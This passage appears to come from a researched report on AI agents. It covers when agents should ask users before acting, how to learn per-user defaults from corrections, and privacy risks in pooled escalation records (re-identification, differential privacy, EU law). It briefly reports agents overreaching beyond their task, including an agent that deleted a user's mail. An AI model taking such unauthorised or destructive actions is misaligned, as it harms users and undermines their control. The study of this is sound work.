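People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated the gap at 20.1 percentage points against approving everything and 14.5 points against the shared decision. The second gap was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead under all three arrangements.

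Yan assigned the later recruits only to the standing-rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Among the earlier participants, whom the software assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approving everything was slightly larger, at 25 points.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most decisions therefore came back to the user during the day, and users usually said yes. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 in a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

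Users who wrote rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40.3% among people who approved every action. This could be partly because cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Ten of the 35 rule-writers had blocked all access to private information. Even with those ten included, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 people who approved every action (35%). Yan's study can't show why, but people who had just written rules may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check.

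Many people chose "ask" because the categories were too broad for them. Before the task, everyone had judged two examples from each category, such as paying a small necessary fee and buying an optional extra that nobody had requested. Rule-writers gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. Someone who would allow the fee but not the extra has no good single rule for spending. A further 51 "ask" rules came from people who had wanted to be asked in both examples, so for them the rule was simply accurate. (Many Claude Code users went the other way and wrote broad rules that let shell commands run without a prompt.)

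The rules took little effort. Yan's totals imply that people spent about 31 seconds setting all four rules and about 98 seconds answering the day's prompts. If they behaved the same way on a second day, they would save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything, but would let more overreach through.

### What the task allowed and what the person wanted

The blocking rates are based on whether an action belonged to the task, which Yan treated separately from whether the person wanted the assistant to act alone, ask first or never do such a thing. Some people would want to approve the $35 airport ride even though it was part of the task. The lounge pass was outside the task, but a tired traveller might be glad of the offer and approve it deliberately, so the 133 approvals should not all be counted as failures of protection.

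Standing rules did not match what people wanted any better than the other approaches did. Outcomes agreed with people's earlier answers about 75% of the time when they approved everything and 74% of the time with the shared decision. After adjustment, agreement was about three points lower with standing rules than with the shared decision, a difference that could be chance. In 56 cases, a person who had set rules and earlier answered "never" got a prompt about the same overreach, and in 24 of them the person approved it. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, while others may have clicked through because no real money or messages were at risk.

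An agent can often judge from the user's instructions whether an action belongs to the task, as Claude Code's auto mode tries to do, but only the user can decide whether they want to be asked. An escalation record doesn't separate these two questions, because a user who refuses a lounge pass may mean "I didn't ask for that" or "I can't afford it".

### One objection rate, two rules

Suppose Asha and Ben each have an agent that does their shopping, and each would object to 1% of the purchases. Each mistaken purchase costs £200. Asha has savings, so she only has to spend 20 minutes returning the item. Ben's rent is due the next day, so a mistake makes the payment fail, and he spends 500 minutes sorting it out with his bank and landlord. Answering a prompt takes either of them 15 seconds.

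| | Loss from a mistake (L) | Expected loss per purchase (pL) | Threshold for asking (c/L) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 20 minutes | 12 seconds | 1.25% | Go ahead |
| Ben | 500 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.05% | Ask |

Asha and Ben each object 1% of the time and differ only in L. A maker could estimate the 1% perfectly from other users' records and still give Asha or Ben the wrong rule. Partial pooling wouldn't help, because it would only produce the same 1% estimate for both.

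If the maker can't tell the two users apart, it should have both agents ask, because the prompts would inconvenience Asha far less than mistakes would harm Ben. But needless prompts encourage approval fatigue, so finding out which kind of user an agent has is worth a little effort.

### Finding out what a mistake would cost

The simplest evidence is a limit that the user states, such as "ask me before spending more than £50". The limit is the amount at which asking becomes worthwhile, where the chance of a mistake (p) times the loss it would cause (L) equals the burden of a prompt (c). If p is 1% and a prompt takes 15 seconds, a £50 limit implies that a mistaken £50 purchase would be as bad for the user as losing about 25 minutes (15 seconds divided by 0.01).

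That inference depends on the user knowing roughly how often the agent makes mistakes. Someone who expects a mistake in one purchase out of ten would set the same £50 limit even if they considered losing £50 only as bad as losing two and a half minutes. A stated limit therefore reflects both the user's tolerance for loss and their distrust of the agent. This matters if the maker uses the limit to guess how the same person feels about deleted files, but not if the agent only obeys the limit.

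A question about consequences measures L more directly. The agent might ask, "If I bought the wrong thing for £200, could you wait two weeks for the refund?" The user can answer in a few seconds without estimating the agent's error rate, but the answer can go out of date. Ben might say yes just after payday and no just before the rent is due.

Users' reactions to past mistakes are also evidence of their risk tolerance. After an agent makes a wrong £30 purchase, one user returns the item and carries on, while another removes the agent's access to their bank card. Unlike answers to hypothetical questions, these reactions are responses to a real loss. But they come only after harm, and a calm response to losing £30 is weak evidence of how the user would react to losing £200.

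Users can also mark things as off limits. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. People whose agents could not access information that users had marked as private reported less concern about privacy and more trust than people whose agents could use everything.

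The experiment also varied when the agent asked. People felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks when the agent asked only after detecting possibly sensitive information than when it asked before every message. This is good evidence for asking selectively. But Zhang and colleagues used one detector for everyone, so they did not test whether a threshold fitted to each person would do better.

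### How preferences vary by task and person

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults on how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. In 15.0% of answers, the person wanted the agent to do the entire task, and in 16.0% they wanted it to do none of it.

People were most willing to hand over travel and communication. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8% wanted no AI involvement. People were divided on personal finance, with 17.0% of answers favouring handing over everything and 18.7% favouring handing over nothing. Some of that division arose because the scenarios covered different financial tasks, but a single default for finance would still suit many users badly.

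Wheeler and colleagues found that income, political views and overall attitude to AI did not reliably predict how much people would delegate, once they accounted for how far people trusted an agent with the particular task. A maker who asks users about the task itself would therefore learn little more from a sign-up questionnaire about these general characteristics.

Wanting to delegate is also different from tolerating risk. Someone may keep a creative task because they enjoy it, and people who feared automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. Others wanted the agent to do most of the work and leave the last step to them. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for this kind of control, so the survey doesn't show how many people would insist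 on it.

For some actions, nearly everyone wants to be asked. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail, for five everyday tasks. They rated how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. Emailing a professor scored 4.65. The other four tasks, including planning a schedule and comparing internships, scored between 2.40 and 2.85.

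The students' answers varied less for the email, with a standard deviation of 0.81, than for the other tasks, where it ranged from 1.27 to 1.47. Part of this difference arises because the email scores were near the top of the scale and had little room to vary. Even so, a shared default of asking before sending would have suited almost all these students, but no single default would have suited them for the other tasks.

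High stakes alone did not make students want a prompt. Identifying the right version of an assignment to submit had the highest stakes of the five tasks, yet it scored only 2.40. The agent only named the file, so the student could check it before submitting, whereas the email went straight to another person and the student could not unsend it. Pochampally and colleagues caution that the two tasks differ in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of being visible to others.

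All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, even though most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the message and still expected a chance to review it. By Yan's two standards, the task authorised the action but the person wanted to be asked. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret. An escalation record would probably not show it, because the user can't reverse a sent email and has nothing to correct in a good one.

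*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which measured willingness to take risks and other preferences among 80,000 people in 76 countries. Preferences varied more within countries than between them. An agent maker that set one level of caution for each country would therefore miss most of this variation, though the survey measured attitudes to risk in general, not what people would let software do.

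### Whether an agent should share its user's caution

The condition pL > c is risk neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 500 minutes as equal to a certain loss of five. Many people would give up more than five minutes to avoid that chance. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) starts from evidence that most people are somewhat risk averse in most circumstances, so at first glance it seems that an agent making decisions for them should be too. The paper treats this as an open question whose answer depends on what alignment requires, why risk attitudes matter to people, how the agent relates to its user and how well the agent performs.

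One reply is that caution suited to a single gamble can be excessive when the gamble is repeated. Suppose an agent books hotels. A non-refundable room saves £10, but 3% of the time the user has to cancel and ends up £100 worse off. A cautious person might reasonably refuse that bet once. Over 100 separate bookings, though, the non-refundable rooms save £670 on average, and the chance of the ten or more cancellations that would leave the user behind is less than one in a thousand. An agent that copied the user's caution on every booking would give up nearly all of that saving to avoid a very small risk.

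The reply works only when losses are small and independent. Ben may be unable to cover the first £100. An agent's mistakes are also often linked, since an agent that has misread the user's dates may book several wrong rooms in a row. A sensible compromise is to go by averages for small, frequent and reversible choices, and to follow the user's own limit for any loss they couldn't easily absorb.

The argument also depends on how the user chose the agent. A personal agent that acts on someone's behalf has good reason to match their attitude to risk. If a maker instead offers a few clearly described settings, from cautious to bold, users can pick one without the agent having to measure that attitude. They would still need to understand what each setting does, and Yan's participants often chose "ask" without knowing how many decisions they would be asked to make.

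### Decisions from a written statement

Users could also describe their preferences in a few sentences and let a language model apply them. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* tested this with 307 smartphone users in the US and the UK. They answered four questions about what they were comfortable sharing and whom they trusted, then together made 14,682 decisions about permission requests from 14 well-known apps. The researchers compared those decisions with the choices a model made with and without each person's statement of preferences.

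The statements helped a little on average. Agreement with the user's decisions rose from 66.5% to 70.4% with GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 69.9% with a model from Mistral. Results varied widely between people, with one person's agreement rising by 54.6 points and another's falling by 33.3. The researchers found that the statements that helped most expressed strong and consistent views, such as granting whatever an app requests. Some of the people whose results got worse had written permissive statements and then refused most requests, or the reverse.

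When a model and a user disagreed over whether to allow a request, the user sided with the model 49% of the time after reading its explanation. A statement of preferences may therefore sometimes capture what people want better than a quick decision does. But the explanation may equally have persuaded users to change their minds, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which happened.

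The study also tried leaving uncertain cases to the user. In one setting, GPT-4o could grant a permission only if it was completely confident, but could refuse one at any confidence above 50%. It decided 64.3% of requests automatically and never granted anything the user had refused, but 30% of its decisions blocked something the user would have allowed. According to the study's other figures, GPT-4o refused about 65% of all requests, so nearly all of these decisions must have been refusals. With so few grants, the absence of wrongful ones is weak evidence that the setting is safe.

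The median user spent 8.3 minutes on the statement. In Yan's study, people who approved every action took about eight seconds per prompt, so a statement takes about as long as 60 prompts. Longer statements worked only slightly better than short ones, and general questions worked about as well as ones about phones. One short statement might therefore serve several tools, which would spread the time spent on it across them, but the researchers tested the statements only on phone permissions.

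### Learning from one person's corrections

An agent could spare its user this work by learning from corrections that the user makes anyway. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current agents do this, using four simulated users based on television characters. Each user had 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, including how much it should do on its own, and some preferences differed between work and personal life. The users never stated a preference outright, but they reacted when the agent got one wrong.

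After 94 ordinary sessions over four simulated months, the best memory system chose the right behaviour 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for agents with no memory and the 45.2% expected from random choice. When the researchers told the agents the preference directly, accuracy was between 96% and 100%. One clear statement therefore helped the agents far more than months of hints, at least for users who know what they want.

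Three of the four memory systems did no better than having no memory. In a sample of 334 decisions by agents using those three systems, the agent had received a relevant preference only seven times. In two cases that Li and colleagues examined, the systems had stored the user's objection but did not retrieve it when it mattered. The best system kept its notes in a file that the agent always read, but it often applied a preference from one part of the user's life to another. Where a user's work and personal preferences differed, it got both right in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. For example, an agent allowed to answer a user's colleagues freely could also start writing to the user's family.

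Retrieving a correction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections from about two months of one person's work with coding agents, then tested six models on 29 checks of that person's preferences. The models satisfied 31.6% of the checks with no record of the corrections, 55.0% with every rule listed in the prompt, and 70.1% when each rule had a defined scope and the agent's work was checked against it.

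TellOnce builds such rules automatically from users' corrections. It first decides whether a correction should outlast the current task and whether it applies everywhere or only to one project. If it can test the rule reliably, it writes a check that can reject an action before the agent takes it. In trials with three simulated users, agents using TellOnce still broke a learned preference in 12.6% to 14.5% of travel-planning questions, and in 34.7% to 68.8% of steps in a harder set of tasks. The next best system did worse in every comparison. These error rates may be tolerable for a preference about tidying up temporary files, but a ban on permanent deletion needs a fixed setting that the agent cannot overlook.

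People often correct an agent by pointing out a problem without stating the result they want. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAsset*, found this in 135 of 331 messages that corrected or clarified a coding agent's work. Their system, also called LiveAsset, infers the desired result by comparing the agent's work before and after the correction. On repeated research and reporting tasks, it met about 92% of the requirements that simulated users had revealed, compared with 74% to 81% for TellOnce.

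LiveAsset checks the result after the agent's actions have taken effect but before the user sees the reply. This leaves time to reword a report, but not to prevent mail from being deleted. The same check would have to run before the deletion to protect the 200 messages.

An agent can learn from corrections that users make in the course of their work, but each correction follows a mistake, and the user has to deal with another whenever the agent misjudges how far the correction applies. Yan suggests that an agent could notice a pattern in someone's decisions and propose a narrow rule for them to confirm. For example, after the user restores a message from their landlord, the mail agent could ask, "Should I always keep mail from this address?" The user could answer in a few seconds.

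## What shared escalation records can reveal about a person

An agent that learns only from its own user's corrections can keep them in that user's account. To set defaults for new users, a maker has to collect many people's corrections, and these can be more sensitive than an ordinary activity log. If someone reverses a payment to a fertility clinic, the entry shows which clinic it was, when the payment went out and that the user changed their mind. The entry for a halted message to a divorce lawyer shows that the user was thinking of writing to one, and it may be the only trace of the message because the agent never sent it.

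People also have more reason to stop an agent when the matter is important to them, so their deliberate stops would probably involve debts, illnesses and quarrels more often than their ordinary mail does.

### Records without names

Removing names from the record gives little protection. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, after removing the names and leaving only the films, ratings and dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) calculated how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find their record.

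Eight dated film ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, knowing six out of eight films was enough to identify 84% of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most-rated.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's program scored every record by how well it matched the known facts, giving rare films more weight than popular ones. It accepted the best match only if its score was well above the second best. They also compared the Netflix data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database and found two very strong matches. They could not confirm these with Netflix, but one matched record suggested political and religious views that the person's public ratings did not.

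Adding more people to a record does little to hide any one of them. Let N be the number of records, δ the minimum chance that a known fact rules out any given dissimilar record, and ε the accepted chance of a false match. Narayanan and Shmatikov proved that an attacker needs at most about

log(N/ε) / log(1/(1 − δ))

facts. If δ is 0.5 and ε is 1%, a million records require 27 facts, and ten million require only 30. The Netflix records required far fewer because most subscribers had rated some films that few others had.

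An escalation record with dates and recipients would probably be just as distinctive. A colleague who saw someone stop their agent twice in meetings, and remembered the days, might find that person's row and read the rest. Altering the entries could prevent this but would also damage the patterns the maker wants to learn. Netflix said it had altered its data, yet when Narayanan and Shmatikov checked two acquaintances' records, only 1 of 306 ratings differed in one and 5 of 229 in the other.

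### What changing recommendations gave away

A maker could keep the rows private and release only the recommendations it derives from them. In 2011 Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, in *You Might Also Like*, showed that recommendations can also reveal what one person did. They studied lists such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought", which draw on thousands or millions of customers. Their method used only information that any visitor could see:

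1. Find some items that the target is known to have, for example from public reviews.
2. Save the list of related items for each of them at regular intervals.
3. Look for a new item that enters or climbs many of those lists at about the same time.
4. If enough lists have changed, infer that the target has just acquired the new item.

The method works because a purchase strengthens the link between the new item and the buyer's other items. Suppose someone has publicly reviewed books on beekeeping, Welsh poetry and tax law. If a book about bankruptcy rises in the related-item lists for all three on the same day, a single buyer is a more likely cause than three separate trends. Obscure items are the most revealing because one purchase can visibly change their lists.

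Calandrino and colleagues tried this on four websites and on a simulated recommender that they built from the Netflix ratings.

| System | People studied | What the researchers already knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch, a site that gave advice based on quiz answers | 5 volunteers | 15 answers each | A third of the secret answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 3 very active users | 200 books each | 6 inferences per user at 90% accuracy, or 58 at 50% |
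| Last.fm, a music service | 9 users | Each person's 500 most-played tracks | For one user, 7 correct inferences at 70% accuracy, or 557 at 21% |
| Amazon | 539 active reviewers | Items each person had reviewed, over 100 on average | Three cases supported by later reviews; overall accuracy unknown |
| Simulated recommender | About 1,570 active users out of 10,000 | A random half of each person's ratings | 4.5% of a month's ratings at 90% accuracy |

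In one of the Amazon cases, a film with a gay theme entered the lists for five items that a customer had reviewed, and its sales rank jumped at about the same time. The program inferred that the customer had bought the film, and he reviewed it within a month. The program made 290,182 inferences about Amazon customers, of which 787 were supported by at least five lists. The case shows that the method can work on a very large shop, but not how often it does, because the researchers could check an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item.

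The other samples were small, and the researchers chose mostly active users, who leave more clues. On most of the systems, the method also recovered only a small part of what a person had done. But even one inference about an illness can be harmful, whether it is right or wrong. As Calandrino and colleagues point out, an insurer or a suspicious spouse may act on a guess that is only 50% likely to be right.

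The inference method differs from collaborative filtering, which guesses a person's answers from those of similar people. On simulated Hunch users, the method was right 73.75% of the time, while a predictor that made such guesses from the same statistics was right 33.75% of the time. Unlike the predictor, which can guess about someone who never contributed data, the inference method works only on people in the record, and it works best on those who resemble nobody else. The users a pooled default serves worst may therefore also be the easiest to expose.

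These accuracy figures may not apply to agents, because they depend on how much each site published and how often it updated its lists. The mechanism does carry over, because it needs only an output that one person's choice can visibly change. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also wrote in its July 2026 *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* that re-identification is generally more likely to succeed on individual records with many detailed attributes.

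A model trained on the records can leak them too. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) reviews research in which people extracted personal data from AI models, and notes that users can also obtain such data by accident. It also cites work on membership inference, which means working out whether a model's training data included a particular person. If a maker trained a model only on records from people who had reversed payments to clinics, anyone who learned that a person was in the training data would know that the person had reversed such a payment.

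### A default that changes after one stop

Suppose a payment agent asks the user before paying a payee if more than 5% of that payee's users have stopped a payment. Sixteen users have paid a small fertility clinic, and none has stopped a payment. Then one of them does. The rate is now 1 in 16, or 6.25%, so everyone else's agent starts asking before it pays the clinic.

From the change alone, an observer could tell only that somebody stopped a payment. But an observer who also knew that a colleague attends the clinic and cancelled an appointment that week could guess who it was. With 10,000 users, one stop would move the rate by only 0.01 percentage points. That could still change the default if the rate was already at the threshold, but the observer would have thousands of people to consider.

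A default that can only be "ask" or "go ahead" reveals less than Amazon's ranked lists. Publishing the rate at which users stop an action reveals more than such a default, because the rate changes with every stop. Suppose 30 of 1,000 users have stopped an action and one more person joins the record. The rate rises to 3.097% if the newcomer stopped the action and falls to 2.997% if not, so anyone who knows who joined can tell what that person did. Rounding both figures to 3%, much as Chrome rounds its inputs, would hide this.

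Personalised defaults can also reveal a particular user's choices. Calandrino and colleagues describe this risk for recommenders that copy the choices of a user's nearest neighbours. If the recommender uses the k most similar users, an attacker creates k fake accounts and gives each the choices the target is known to have made. About eight known choices are enough in a dataset with hundreds of thousands of users. Each fake account's nearest neighbours are then the other fakes and the target, so any recommendation outside the copied choices must come from the target.

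Someone could do the same with an agent by copying a colleague's known choices into fake accounts and seeing which payments those accounts' agents stopped to ask about. If the agents asked about one particular clinic, the colleague's own record would be the likely reason. Calandrino and colleagues reported no experiment with fake accounts. A model that draws on many users at once would be harder to exploit this way, and charging for accounts would make the attack more expensive.

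### Minimum group sizes and slower updates

The simplest defence is to use a learned default only when enough people have contributed to it. If the payment agent required answers from 1,000 users before using a default, the clinic would have no default of its own, and the agent would fall back on a general rule for medical payments or ask the user.

This defence is most harmful for unusual actions, where an escalation record would be most useful. A maker already has a good idea of how to handle newsletters, and mainly needs other people's experience for actions that few users have encountered. Merging those actions into broader categories makes the groups larger, but it also puts a disputed clinic bill in the same category as a routine prescription.

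A large group doesn't always protect its members' privacy. If everyone in it gave the same answer, the group's rate reveals each person's choice. An attacker could also meet a minimum group size of 20 by adding 19 fake accounts that approve everything, so that any stop must come from the one real user.

K-anonymity, a common way to protect personal records, alters a dataset until every combination of identifying details appears in at least k records. Narayanan and Shmatikov explain that this fails on data such as film ratings, where people differ in thousands of ways and an attacker might know any of the details. A maker that wants to share data outside the company would do better to share a few rates than a table of users with their names removed.

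Less frequent updates also help, because they mix one person's choice with many other people's. Last.fm updated its lists only once during the six-month experiment, and Calandrino and colleagues believe this made their inferences less accurate. (Last.fm also changed its algorithm during that time, so the delay may not explain all of the difference.) They suggest updating the least popular items only a few times a year. If an agent's defaults were updated that rarely, new users would keep getting a bad one for months after others had started to object to it.

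An opt-out is useful only if it keeps a user's choices out of the pooled record. Calandrino and colleagues note that Amazon customers could exclude a purchase from their own recommendations but not from everyone else's. An agent could offer to keep a particular stop private. However, the people who used that option would probably be those with the most sensitive objections, so the default would be based on an underestimate of how many people object.

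### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two records that differ only in one person's data. A method M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, including one person's data can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without that data. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 times.

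A maker can meet this definition by adding random noise to a rate before using it. If n users each give one answer, changing one answer moves the rate by 1/n. Noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero, then needs a scale of 1/(nε), which is also the average size of the noise. The table shows the effect on a true rate of 3% at ε = 1, beside the standard error from sampling a limited number of users.

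| Users | Scale of the noise | Standard error from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 (2 percentage points) | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 0.002 (0.2 points) | 0.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 (0.01 points) | 0.17 points |

With 50 users, the noise has an 18% chance of pushing the published figure above 5% and an 11% chance of pushing it below zero. With 10,000 users, the noise hardly matters. But 50 users are too few to estimate a 3% rate well even without noise, and by 500 users the sampling error is clearly larger than the error from the noise. For a single rate, then, adding noise to protect privacy reduces accuracy only slightly once the maker has enough data to learn anything useful.

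In the clinic example, with 16 users and ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points. The agent asks when the published rate exceeds 5%, which happens about 22% of the time if nobody has stopped a payment and about 59% of the time if one person has. An observer who began by thinking that a stop was as likely as not could be about 72% sure of one after seeing the agent ask, whereas without noise the observer would be certain. But the noise also makes the agent often ask when it needn't and fail to ask when it should, so a maker might as well not learn a default from 16 people.

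The noise needed to protect users rises with the number of rates a maker publishes. Suppose 10,000 users each contribute to 200 different rates, and the maker wants ε = 1 for all 200 rates together. The simplest way is to give each rate ε = 0.005, which makes the scale of the noise 0.02, the same as for a single rate from 50 users at ε = 1. Updating one rate every week for four years would require about as much noise in each update. More careful accounting can reduce the noise, but each extra release still weakens the protection.

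Privacy is another reason for a maker to count people instead of events. In the earlier example of 100 mail users, the ten who watched their agents most closely each made 200 of the 2,900 decisions. Changing one such user's answers could move the rate by 6.9 points if every decision counts equally, but by only one point if every person does, so the maker needs about a seventh as much noise by counting people.

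For collaborative filtering, the noise has to protect a whole table showing how strongly choosing one item goes with choosing another. *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (Mironov and McSherry, 2009) adapted leading algorithms from the Netflix contest to satisfy differential privacy. According to Calandrino and colleagues, this approach builds a private version of the table but loses some accuracy. An agent's maker could use such a table to record that people who stop replies also tend to stop deletions, without exposing which people did so.

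The 2009 method did not cover a table that keeps changing. In 2011, Calandrino and colleagues wrote that existing techniques for continuous updates failed when a system published a list for every item, and they called a private, constantly updated recommender an open problem. A maker that revises 20 defaults twice a year has a much easier task than a shop that updates millions of lists every day.

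Differential privacy limits only what people reveal by taking part, so a predictor can still make accurate guesses about them. If nearly everyone who stops an agent from sending replies also stops it from deleting things, a predictor can guess that a new user will do both, whether or not that person's data is in the record.

### Keeping records on the user's device

Adding noise to a published result doesn't protect users from the maker, which still holds the original records. *Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* (Hua, Xia and Zhong, 2015) proposes a way to train a recommender without giving it anyone's ratings. Matrix factorization is a form of collaborative filtering similar to Wu and colleagues' graph model. The method separates the calculations that use private ratings from those the recommender performs, and uses differential privacy to keep ratings and profiles hidden from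 the recommender.

On-device learning would make an agent's escalation record harder to interpret. A maker that never sees individual stops can't check why users made them, so the device would have to sort the stops by reason before it contributed anything. On-device learning also protects privacy less when the agent runs on the maker's servers, since those servers already handle the user's mail and payments.

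Another approach is to learn only from people who don't mind sharing their data. In *Controlling privacy in recommender systems* (2014), Xin and Jaakkola found that a moderate number of these "public" users was enough to make reasonably accurate recommendations to everyone else. That may work better for films than for permissions, because willingness to share data is closely related to what the agent's maker wants to predict. People who volunteer their escalation records may be the least likely to object when an agent shares something, so a default based on those records could be too permissive for everyone else.

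Partial pooling is a simpler way to divide the work. The maker can publish a starting rate and strength for each common kind of action, calculated from large groups with noise added. Each user's agent can then combine those figures on the device with the user's own stops, which stay there. Its predictions are less specific than those collaborative filtering can make, but the agent can ask the user about rare and sensitive actions instead.

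### When EU law treats the records as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. According to draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a person can be identifiable without a name if someone could distinguish them from others and treat them differently by means that person or organization is reasonably likely to use. An escalation record linked to user accounts is therefore personal data for the agent's maker. It is still personal data if the maker replaces account names with codes but can connect those codes to people.

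The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. If a maker sends coded records to an independent research institute that has no realistic way to identify anyone, the records may be anonymous for the institute. If the maker sends them to a contractor that analyses them on the maker's behalf, they remain personal data for both. The EDPB also cites *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must tell people which recipients will get their data, even if those recipients can't identify them.

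The EDPB's draft guidelines set out three tests, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that passes all three is safe to treat as anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. A rate calculated from 10,000 users, with noise added, has a good chance of passing, but a row listing one person's stops by date probably wouldn't pass. The draft was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final tests may differ.

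A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous either. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB asks regulators to judge each model separately. To count as anonymous, a model must leave only an insignificant chance that someone could extract the personal data it was trained on or obtain that data through queries, deliberately or by accident. A graph model that stores a list of numbers for each user to predict that user's choices would have difficulty meeting this standard, while a short table of defaults would have a better chance.

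The EU is also revising the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they wanted to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data but still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.
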